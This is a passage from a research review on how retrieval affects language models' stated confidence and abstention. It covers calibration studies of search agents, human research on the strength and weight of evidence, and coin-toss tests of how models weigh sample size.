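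Xuan and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested each on three question sets. Compared with ordinary search training, ECE fell in all nine cases, by 23% to 69%. The largest drop, from 0.61 to 0.19, was on SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training. AUROC also rose in all nine cases, for example from 0.60 to 0.70 for the smallest model on Natural Questions. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Their models were also better calibrated than the ordinarily trained ones when they replaced the Wikipedia index with a live web search.

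The ECE and the Brier score are almost identical in these results. That would happen if the trained models nearly always stated a confidence close to 0% or 100%. If so, they learned to sort their answers into two groups but not to express degrees of doubt.

Xu and colleagues repeated the method with Qwen2.5-7B on eight question sets. Average ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.30, but accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 33.5%, and ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.27 to 0.42. The older Brier reward did better in their tests, with an average ECE of 0.19 and an accuracy of 36.7%. The two teams disagree about which reward is best, but both cut average overconfidence substantially without removing search, so at least part of the overconfidence comes from how developers train search agents.

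### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) approached the same problem through abstention, asking whether models decline to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. They define context as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in the passages. For example, a passage that places Ali in Paris is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient.

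The answer only has to be plausible, so a passage that contradicts the right answer can still provide sufficient context. A program can therefore apply the definition without being given the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult examples, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of them. They then used it to label questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time. It labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions.

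Adding passages made the models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence.

These percentages cover all questions, including those the passages answer, where a model should stop abstaining. Gemini's fall from 100% is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The results for insufficient context are stronger evidence, because the models often gave a wrong answer there instead of abstaining. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest of the four models compared, had particular trouble avoiding wrong answers.

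Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would not be a good rule either, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess could get right. In other cases, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model filled in the rest from its training, or it could have answered without the passages.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right with a yes-or-no label for sufficient context, which came from a smaller model that needs less compute. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two signals into a predicted chance of error. The system abstains when that chance is above a cutoff that the operator chooses. A hospital might choose a low cutoff and accept getting fewer answers.

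At most cutoffs, combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate gave higher accuracy among the answered questions than using the estimate alone. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest cutoffs, and more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, there was no gain because the fitted formula gave the label no weight. Where the label helped, the model's own estimate must have left out something about whether the passages were sufficient. This supports the second view more directly than the drop in abstention does.

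Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, replaced the yes-or-no label for sufficiency with a scale. They gave a model the same question with different sets of evidence, sampled several answers for each set, and used the share of right answers as the measure of sufficiency. They then trained the model to predict this share before answering. For Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, this lowered the Brier score on MuSiQue from 0.184 to 0.134. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieved most of that improvement, lowering the score to 0.142. Training also raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79, which rescaling can't do because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

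### Newer models

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, but a larger test with newer models gave the opposite result for the first search. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about items that appeared in the Minecraft wiki only after March 2025. They gave 27 models access to an older copy of the wiki, so the right response was to admit not knowing. On average, the models did so on 17.1% of the questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

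The two studies count different things. Thakur and colleagues count abstentions only on questions that the models should not be able to answer, so their figure can't fall just because the retrieved passages supply answers. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro always abstained in the other study, but the models in theirs rarely did. Many of those models invented an answer or denied that the item existed. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made up a number when asked without retrieval how much protection copper horse armor gives, but abstained with retrieval. The older wiki pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which makes it easier to notice that copper is missing.

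More retrieval undid part of the gain. When the models could request up to two further retrieval rounds, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Raising k from five to ten also lowered correct abstention on average across the 11 models Thakur and colleagues tested this way. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further retrieval it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

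The later rounds also included a prompt about whether the passages were enough to answer the question, so the extra passages may not be the only cause. Still, this is evidence that retrieving more passages can make a model that already uses retrieval answer too readily.

Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search and found a smaller effect. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

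Instructions can offset an effect of this size. In six of the models, a prompt that presented abstention as a valid response raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. How often a model answers therefore depends partly on what its instructions appear to encourage, so abstention rates measure confidence only indirectly.

### Systems that browse the web

Tests of web-browsing systems record the systems' stated confidence. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, put 289 hard Chinese-language questions to 24 models and search products and concluded that search increases calibration error. For example, DeepSeek-R1's expected calibration error was 59% without search and 65% in DeepSeek's search product.

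Search also lowered the model's accuracy, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82% without search and 73% with it. Calibration got worse because confidence fell by less than accuracy did.

Most of the other comparisons are between different models. The nine search products had a lower average ECE than the 15 models without search, at 49% compared with 67%, but the difference may not be due to search. OpenAI's Deep Research had the lowest ECE, at 9%, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the same model without search.

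The strongest support for the second view in their data comes from two modes of ByteDance's Doubao. Its deep search mode was right 26.0% of the time with an ECE of 61%, and its standard mode was right 18.7% of the time with an ECE of 37%. By the same estimate, average confidence was about 87% in the deep mode and 56% in the standard one, so confidence was about 31 points higher in the deep mode while accuracy was only about 7 points higher. The modes may differ in more than how much they search, though. The grading instructions also count a missing confidence as 100%, which could distort the figures for any system that often left it out.

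*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) found strong overconfidence in two web agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard English-language browsing questions. The better agent was right on only 53% of the answers it gave with 90% to 94% confidence. The study did not test the agents without search, so it can't show whether searching caused the overconfidence. The prompt also told the agents to assume that every question has an answer.

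The agents' confidence was still useful for ranking answers. Almost none of the answers below 70% confidence were right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. Ou and colleagues used this to decide when an agent should try again. The agent starts over if its confidence is below a threshold chosen on separate questions. If ten attempts all fall short, it returns the most confident answer. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A confidence-weighted vote over ten attempts scored about the same, at 52.2%.

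### How both views can be true

The first view is mostly about average calibration, and the pilot study by Xuan and colleagues is about confidence in wrong answers. The two are connected. Let A be accuracy, W the average confidence when wrong and V the average confidence when right. Then average confidence minus accuracy is:

$$\bar{c} - A = (1 - A)\,W - A\,(1 - V)$$

If the model is almost fully confident in its right answers, its overconfidence is roughly the share of its answers that are wrong times its average confidence in them. Retrieval can lower the share of wrong answers while raising the model's confidence in them.

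On Natural Questions, multiplying the pilot's error rate by the model's confidence when wrong gives an estimated ECE of 0.845 × 0.879 = 0.74 without search and 0.569 × 0.948 = 0.54 after search training. The second estimate is close to the 0.53 that Xuan and colleagues measured for the trained version. Overall calibration probably improved by about 20 points, even though the model became more confident in its mistakes. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 0.70 both before and after training, because accuracy rose by only 9 points while confidence when wrong rose by 11.

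Most of this evidence compares some retrieval with none, but *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares worse retrieval with better. Nine models answered the same 830 questions, with five results per search, first using word-overlap search and then a strong neural retriever. With the neural retriever, calibration error fell for seven models and rose for two, o3 and Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 69% to 55%, while accuracy rose from 15% to 35%. These figures imply that GPT-4.1's average confidence also rose, from roughly 84% to 90%, as we would expect under either view.

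Calibration gets worse when evidence becomes harder to find, even though the models search more. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), Lu, Zeng and colleagues kept these questions in English but translated most of the supporting documents into other languages. GPT-OSS-120B then searched about 30 times per question instead of 25, but its accuracy fell from 38% to 15% and its calibration error rose from 43% to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from 2026, also searched more, and its calibration error rose from 12% to 19%.

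GPT-OSS-120B's average confidence appears to have fallen from about 81% to 73% with the extra searches, which suggests that searching alone does not raise confidence. This 8-point drop was smaller than the 23-point drop in accuracy.

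## The case from human judgment: small samples and unwarranted certainty

People also often fail to lower their confidence enough when their evidence is poor. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s. The third view of retrieval is based on one of their explanations, that people respond more to how one-sided the evidence is than to how much of it there is. If models do the same, they will be most overconfident when they have only a few passages, all of which agree.

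### The law of small numbers

According to the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a random sample of coin flips gets close to the coin's true rate as the sample grows. This does not hold reliably for small samples. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "law of small numbers" to the mistaken belief that small samples also resemble the population they come from. They had studied how confident researchers were that an experimental result would replicate, and found that even people with statistical training drew bold conclusions from small samples.

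Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrated the belief with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger hospital and about 15 in the smaller. Over a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. When asked which hospital recorded more such days, 56% of people said the numbers would be about the same, 22% chose the larger hospital and 22% chose the smaller.

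The correct answer is the smaller hospital. At least 10 of its 15 births must be boys, which has a 15% chance and happens about 55 days a year. At the larger hospital, at least 28 of 45 must be boys, which has a 7% chance and happens about 25 days a year.

In experiments with financial incentives, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017, *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*) found that participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails. Participants also underestimated how often a large sample would come out close to half heads.

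### Strength and weight

Dale Griffin and Tversky developed a theory of confidence from this. Tversky presented a draft in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), and the two published it in 1992 as *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They distinguished the strength of evidence, such as the share of heads in a sample or the warmth of a letter of recommendation, from its weight, such as the size of the sample or the credibility of the letter's writer. Probability theory prescribes how to combine the two. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people give strength too much influence relative to weight, which makes them overconfident when a little evidence points strongly one way and underconfident when a lot of evidence points weakly one way.

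They tested this with 16 Stanford students, who had to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five. The students did not know which side. They received samples with more heads than tails and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. If both biases are equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of heads after h heads and t tails are:

$$\frac{P(\text{favours heads} \mid h, t)}{P(\text{favours tails} \mid h, t)} = \frac{0.6^h \cdot 0.4^t}{0.4^h \cdot 0.6^t} = 1.5^{\,h-t}$$

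Only the lead of heads over tails matters. Three heads and no tails give odds of 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 3.375/4.375 = 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also give 77%, because seven of the heads cancel the seven tails. With n for the number of spins, the lead can be split into weight and strength:

$$h - t = n \times \frac{h-t}{n}$$

The first factor is the weight and the second is the strength. Because they are multiplied, doubling either one should have the same effect on the odds. The table shows the students' median confidence for each sample, with heads listed before tails.

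| Correct probability | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% (2–1) | 60% (3–2) | 55% (5–4) | 54.5% (9–8) | |
| 77% | 85% (3–0) | 80% (4–1) | 66.9% (6–3) | 59.5% (10–7) | |
| 88% | | 92.5% (5–0) | 77% (7–2) | 64.5% (11–6) | 60% (19–14) |

All samples in the same row justify the same confidence, but the students' confidence falls from left to right. They were 8 points overconfident after 3–0 and 17.5 points underconfident after 10–7. After 19–14, they were only slightly more confident than if they had been guessing, although there was an 88% probability that the coin favoured heads.

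The 2–1 and 6–3 samples in the table differ only in weight, because heads make up two thirds of both. Tripling the number of spins should raise confidence by 17 points, but it raised median confidence by about 4.

The students were sometimes more confident in the weaker sample. The 19–14 sample is better evidence than the 3–0 sample, but they were 25 points less confident in it. A forecaster who regularly made this mistake would do worse on AUROC as well as on ECE.

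The theory also explains two older findings that seemed to conflict. Ward Edwards concluded in the 1960s that people update their beliefs too cautiously, while Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people update them too boldly. Edwards had shown people large samples of moderate strength, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had asked about fairly strong effects in small samples.

In another experiment, Griffin and Tversky found that people look at how well evidence fits the answer they have in mind and neglect how well it fits the alternative. Fifty students estimated the probability that a coin was biased to land heads 60% of the time, given results such as seven heads in twelve spins. When the alternative was a coin that landed heads 25% of the time, the correct probability for that result was 95%, and the median answer was 65%. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct probability dropped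 to 54%, but the median answer dropped only to 55%. The same neglect would make a distractor look like support, as when a passage about a rock singer who died young fits Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone but also fits many other singers.

Outside coin experiments, the theory is harder to test because nobody can say exactly how much a piece of evidence is worth. In the draft, 111 students predicting events such as football results averaged 77% confidence and 62% accuracy. Sixty others, predicting their own answers to an opinion poll, averaged 81% confidence and 87% accuracy. Griffin and Tversky attribute the difference to people having far more evidence about themselves than about future events. That is plausible, but neither study measured how much evidence people had.

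### A smaller effect when people bet money

A study of sixteen students imagining a coin is weak evidence for a general theory. *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with 111 people, real dice and real money. The experimenters secretly picked one of two cups, rolled its 3, 5, 9 or 17 dice and announced the colours. The dice in one cup had six white sides and four blue ones, and those in the other cup had the reverse, so the correct probabilities are the same as for the coin. Participants then chose which colour to bet on at each of 19 different odds. The odds at which they switched colours showed how probable they thought each cup was.

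Antoniou and colleagues found the same effect, but it was much smaller. They compared the strongest and the heaviest sample within groups that justify the same confidence, such as 3–0 and 10–7. The average difference was 6.1 points, against 20.6 points in the original study. Participants put 68% on the likelier cup after 3–0 and 60% after 10–7, when the correct figure for both was 77%. Their estimates for all other samples were also too low, so the overconfidence on small samples disappeared in this experiment.

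That last result depends on a correction for risk aversion. Someone who dislikes risk will accept a poor payout on the likelier colour, which makes them look surer than they are. Without the correction, the estimates are 88% after 3–0 and 71% after 10–7, so the small sample again produces overconfidence. With or without it, the estimate is higher after 3–0 than after 10–7. The comparison between small and large samples is therefore a better basis for predictions about models than the claim that small samples make people overconfident in absolute terms. However, a model that states its confidence is like the students in the original study, who wrote down a number and bet nothing.

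How people express a judgment may also affect how they weigh evidence. Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, varied strength and weight separately in two simple perceptual tasks. Response times suggest that people gave the two about equal importance when they chose an answer. They overemphasized strength only when they rated their confidence. If models did the same, extra passages could improve their answers as much as they should but raise their stated confidence too little.

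*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains similar errors differently. In its model, people perceive the value of evidence imprecisely, so they infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. Here a strong signal is one that should change a person's mind a lot, whatever its mix of strength and weight. The results 3–0 and 10–7 are equally strong by that standard, so imprecise perception does not by itself explain why people treat them differently.

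### More information and more confidence

The coin experiment suggests that people respond too little to the amount of evidence, but other research suggests that they respond too much. Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that people became more confident in their judgments about a case study as they received more information, while their accuracy hardly changed. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence also rose more than accuracy.

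The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes a study in which college football experts predicted the winners of games from the teams' statistics, such as average yards gained, without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six statistics per team and received six more at each of four further steps, for a total of 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%, so the gap grew from 5 to 12 percentage points.

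Tsai and colleagues propose that people do not account for their limited ability to use extra information. An expert with 30 statistics has more information than one with six, but may not be able to combine it any better. The psychologist Art Markman, who wrote the blog post, adds that a longer list gives people more freedom to pick figures that fit what they already believe.

Extra information can make predictions worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans who knew the teams' names earned less money than fans who did not, yet believed that knowing the names had helped them.

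Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer and then write down a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing down a reason against it made their confidence more realistic. Their data also suggested that confidence depends on the amount and strength of the evidence supporting the chosen answer. Evidence against that answer seems to have little effect unless something draws attention to it.

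Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, suggest that consistency explains why people underreact to 30 more spins of a coin but overreact to 24 more football statistics. The information Oskamp added mostly agreed with what his participants already had, which made the evidence more coherent. When new information conflicts with the old, people become less sure. Brenner and colleagues cite a study of baseball predictions in which adding conflicting facts about a team, such as good pitching and poor hitting, generally made people give wider ranges for its number of wins.

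The two cases also differ in how informative the added evidence is. Each spin of the coin is as informative as the one before it, so a large sample justifies much more confidence than a small one with the same share of heads. The later football statistics barely improved the predictions, so they justified almost no additional confidence. People respond to the amount of evidence in both cases, but not in proportion to how informative it is.

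### Missing the other side

If consistency drives confidence, removing half the evidence should make people more confident whenever it removes the disagreement. Brenner and colleagues tested this with six short legal cases. Some students read both sides' arguments, some read the background and one side's arguments, and some read only the background. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

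Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's. Students who had read only one side gave narrower ranges than those who had read both, at 10.4 votes compared with 11.1, but their predictions were no more accurate. Those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate, with an average error of 22 percentage points instead of 18. The difference in the ranges is small, but students who had seen less evidence should have given wider ranges. The narrower ranges appeared again when 203 other students watched actors present the arguments on video.

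The instructions had told the students repeatedly that they were seeing only part of the material. They could also have guessed most of the missing arguments, because neither side introduced new facts. In a later experiment, half of the students first had to rate whether the other side's arguments would be stronger or weaker than the ones they had read. Answering this question reduced the gap between the two sides' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Most of these students also said that they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. They knew the right principle but did not apply it unprompted, since the ranges in the earlier experiments showed the opposite.

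Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. The full version had three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Most participants read only the neutral point and one set of arguments. They rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as people who read the full article did.

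People who read only part of the article were also more confident than those who read all of it (71 versus 65 on a scale from 0 to 100). When some of them then read the missing arguments, their confidence fell by about 4 points. Many also changed their minds, and the group ended up recommending a merger about as often as people who had read everything from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to be harder to change. The results matched those of their first experiment, although the confidence question was exploratory and they had not preregistered a hypothesis about it.

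Whether the school should merge has no right answer, so this experiment measures confidence but not calibration. Like the legal cases, it also changes two things at once, since the shorter article contains less evidence and is more one-sided. Higher confidence with half the information is therefore consistent with people responding to strength, but it does not show how they would respond to a shorter article that was still balanced.

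### What the theory predicts for retrieval

Carried over to a language model with retrieved passages, the human findings give the following predictions.

| Retrieved passages | Predicted stated confidence |
|---|---|
| One or two that agree | Too high |
| Many, with a modest majority for the right answer | Too low |
| More passages that agree with the earlier ones but add no information | Rises, while accuracy stays the same |
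| Only one side of a dispute | Higher than with both sides |

The theory's predictions overlap with both of the other views. Like the view that more evidence improves calibration, the theory implies that a model with little evidence is overconfident and that more evidence can help. It also implies that a model can go from overconfident to underconfident when the extra passages disagree. The football study's result fits the view that retrieval inflates confidence.

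The theory and the inflation view make different predictions when passages conflict. Suppose a model has three passages that support its answer, and another search adds seven more in favour and seven against, all equally reliable and independent. As with the coin, the lead is still three, so the evidence supports the answer as much as before. The model would become more confident if retrieving anything at all inflates confidence, but much less confident if confidence follows strength. Experiments on models are needed to decide between these predictions.

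Distractors are harder to fit into the coin analogy. A tails result counts against heads, but a passage about another band counts neither for nor against Malfunkshun. If a model measures strength as the share of all passages that support its answer, distractors will lower its confidence. If it counts only the passages that support or contradict the answer, distractors won't change its confidence. The human studies don't show which comparison is better.

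### Retrieved passages are not a random sample

The main objection to the analogy is that a retriever picks the passages that best fit the query instead of drawing them at random. Five passages that agree are therefore not comparable to five coin spins that all land heads.

How the reported spins were chosen affects what we can infer about the coin. Suppose someone spins it 17 times and reports three of the results, all heads. If the three were picked at random, the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. If the person instead reports three heads whenever at least three come up, the probability is only 50.3%, because at least three heads are almost certain with either kind of coin. The chance is 99.99% if the coin favours heads and 98.8% if it favours tails.

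The general rule is to ask how likely these passages were to appear if the answer is right and how likely if it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{passages})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passages})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{passages} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{passages} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

A query that already contains a guess, such as "Andrew Wood lead singer Malfunkshun", tends to retrieve passages that mention both names. If the retriever would have found similar passages for a wrong guess, the last fraction is close to one and their agreement is weak evidence.

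A single passage can also be much stronger evidence than a single coin spin. Each spin multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but one passage from a reliable source can settle a question. The article that identifies Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun is enough for that step of the answer, and a model that is 95% confident after reading it may be well calibrated. High confidence after one passage is evidence of bias only if the passage warrants less confidence.

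Retrieving more passages also doesn't offer the same protection as a larger random sample. More spins of a coin bring the share of heads closer to its true rate, but retrieving more passages doesn't remove any bias in the collection or the ranking.

We can't use the numbers from the coin experiment to work out how confident a model should be after three passages or ten. The research on one-sided evidence is more applicable, because its participants also judged material that someone else had selected. They made too little allowance for what was missing, even though they had been told about it in the instructions. A model typically sees only the passages that the retriever chose and gets no information about the ones it left out. To test whether a model neglects the weight of evidence, researchers have to control how much evidence each passage provides, as Griffin and Tversky did with the spins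 of their coin, and not just count the passages.

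## Do language models take account of how much evidence they have?

The view drawn from human judgment predicts that models ignore how much evidence they have, so retrieving very little will not make them cautious. The view that retrieval inflates confidence predicts the opposite mistake, that more text makes a model surer even if it adds no information.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to control exactly how much evidence a model had, as Griffin and Tversky did with people.

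### Measuring the weight of a belief

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability. If every probability is equally likely at the start, someone who has seen k heads in n tosses should give heads on the next toss a probability of:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so the estimate is 50% both times. One more head raises the first estimate to 3/5, or 60%, but the second only to 22/43, or 51%. How far an estimate moves in response to new evidence therefore shows how much evidence is behind it, which the estimate alone does not.

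Li and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They gave a model some old tosses, added sixteen new ones and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different shares of heads among the old tosses (π) and the new ones (κ), and fitted a line to the answers:

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa \qquad\qquad w = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}$$

The slope a is the influence the old tosses still have, and S is the influence of the 16 new ones. Multiplying a/S by 16 gives w, the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. If a model gave the old and new sets equal influence, w would be 16 however many old tosses there were.

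The old tosses came either as a list of outcomes or as a summary, such as 48 heads and 16 tails in 64 observations. The models also answered two versions of the question: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and how probable heads was on the next toss. Neither the format of the tosses nor the version of the question should affect the weight.

### Results for nine open models

The nine models have between 8 and 397 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. The table shows how many tosses' worth of weight they gave the 64 old tosses. The correct figure is 64 in every case.

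| Model | Listed, next 100 | Summarised, next 100 | Listed, next toss | Summarised, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
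| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The 64 earlier tosses counted as only 20 to 53 when they were listed, and as anywhere from 9 to 151 when they were summarised. Errors this large can noticeably change the estimate. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the estimate should be 74%, and four heads in the next 16 should lower it to 65%. If the first 64 tosses count as only 9, the same rule gives 44%, which makes tails more likely than heads. If they count as 151, it gives 70%.

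The three largest models were no more accurate than the smaller ones. Their weights were off by a factor of 2.5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The weights are consistent with models taking some account of how much evidence they have. Li and colleagues also tested smaller sets of old tosses on the six models they ran on their own hardware. When the question was about the next 100 tosses, the three smallest models gave 8 listed tosses the weight of 17 to 21 tosses, and 64 the weight of 19 to 40. People also give too much weight to small samples and too little to large ones. But the pattern depended on the wording of the question. When the question was about the next toss, none of the six models gave 8 listed tosses the weight of more than 8, and Qwen3.8-27B gave them the weight of about one.

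Before any new tosses, the six models' answers to the next-toss question in effect repeated the share of heads in the summary. Their estimates for a summary with 25% heads and one with 75% differed by roughly 47 to 53 points, whether the summaries covered 8 tosses or 64. By the ideal rule, the gap should be 40 points after 8 tosses and 48 after 64. The share of heads is a defensible estimate of the coin's bias, but someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is based on 8 tosses or 64.

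### Why the weight goes wrong

Li and colleagues propose that these models do not keep a count of their evidence. Each answer is a fresh estimate from whatever text the model attends to, so the weight depends on how the text presents the evidence. In one test they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the list. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, but the weight still fell from about 14 to 4. (This test used the token probabilities for the next outcome, which give lower weights.)

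In another test, they changed the internal state of two 8-billion-parameter models to make them predict as if they had been shown more heads or more tails. Sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. This result did not hold for Qwen3.8-27B, where the change lasted about as well as the effect of real tosses.

Some of the high weights come from copying. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and then sixteen new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses repeated the old share of heads. Its weight of 100 is an average of these answers and others that used the new tosses.

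### Writing the counts out first

The errors almost disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 when the tosses were listed, and of 16 to 107 when they were summarised. With reasoning, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, and 16 tosses the weight of 15 or 16. In 94% to 99% of cases, the models wrote down the old and new counts, added them and worked out the answer from the total.

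The models also followed their written counts when these were wrong. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a list that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. When a miscount implied a different answer from the true count, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that matched its own count in 179 of 183 cases. Counting also made replies long. With 64 listed tosses, a typical reply took between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, depending on the model.

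Three commercial models from 2026 did better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were listed or summarised. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave them a weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol, also without reasoning, gave listed tosses a weight of 67 to 72 but summarised ones only 39 to 49. The large errors were therefore found in open models that answer immediately, and may not occur in the strongest systems.

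### Solving a puzzle about sample size

In earlier tests, researchers asked models about sample size directly. In 2023, Talboy and Fuller gave three chatbots the hospital problem in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard got it wrong, and GPT-4 got it right.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used that problem and two others, and ran each one 100 times per model. In the second, 25 men register at one post office each day and 100 at another, and the model must say which office records more days with an average height of at least six feet. The answer is the one with 25, because the averages of small groups vary more. The third has two urns with the same mix of red and green beads. The model can draw 9 times from an urn of 10 beads or 15 times from an urn of 100, putting each bead back, and must choose the urn that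 gives it the better chance of guessing the majority colour. If 60% of the beads are red, guessing the colour drawn more often is right 73% of the time after 9 draws and 79% after 15, so the larger urn is better.

| Correct answers | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

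All three puzzles depend on larger samples being more reliable. GPT-4 and Llama each got one of them right every time and another wrong every time, so they did not apply this principle consistently. The hospital problem has also been in print since the 1970s, so models may have learned its answer from their training data.

Even a perfect score on these puzzles would not show how models form beliefs. Each puzzle mentions two sample sizes and requires a comparison, which prompts the model to consider sample size. In the coin task, as in retrieval, the question is about something else, so the model has to take account of the amount of evidence without being prompted.

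### More statements as a point in favour

A test with written statements comes closer to retrieval. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 39 short statements about the behaviour of two groups of animals. The behaviour was good in 18 of the 26 statements about one group and 9 of the 13 about the other, which is the same share. The models then had to choose which group to pick a teammate from. In a second task, they received 24 statements about one company and 12 about another, two thirds of them favourable in each case, and had to choose which stock to buy.

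On average, the models chose the group with fewer statements 15% of the time and the company with fewer statements 31% of the time. People chose them 46% and 40% of the time, with about 100 people doing each task. So the amount of evidence affected the models more than it affected people.

Mai and colleagues are too strict in counting any preference for the option with more statements as an illusion. If we treat good statements like heads in coin flips, the ideal rule gives 19/28 = 67.9% for the larger set of statements about animals and 10/15 = 66.7% for the smaller set. Because the first estimate is slightly higher, someone who followed the rule would always pick the group with more statements.

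In follow-up tests on four of the models, most choices were close to even when both groups had the same number of statements and the same share of good ones, so the preference did come mainly from the amount. When the amounts were about equal but the shares differed, the models usually preferred the higher share. The decisive test gave the larger group a slightly lower share of good statements (16 of 24 against 9 of 13 for the animals, and 14 of 22 against 8 of 12 for the companies). The smaller group was then the better choice by both the raw share and the ideal rule, though by less than two points under the rule. The models still chose it only 22% to 35% of the time for animals and 35% to 57% for companies, where only Llama 3 8B was above half.

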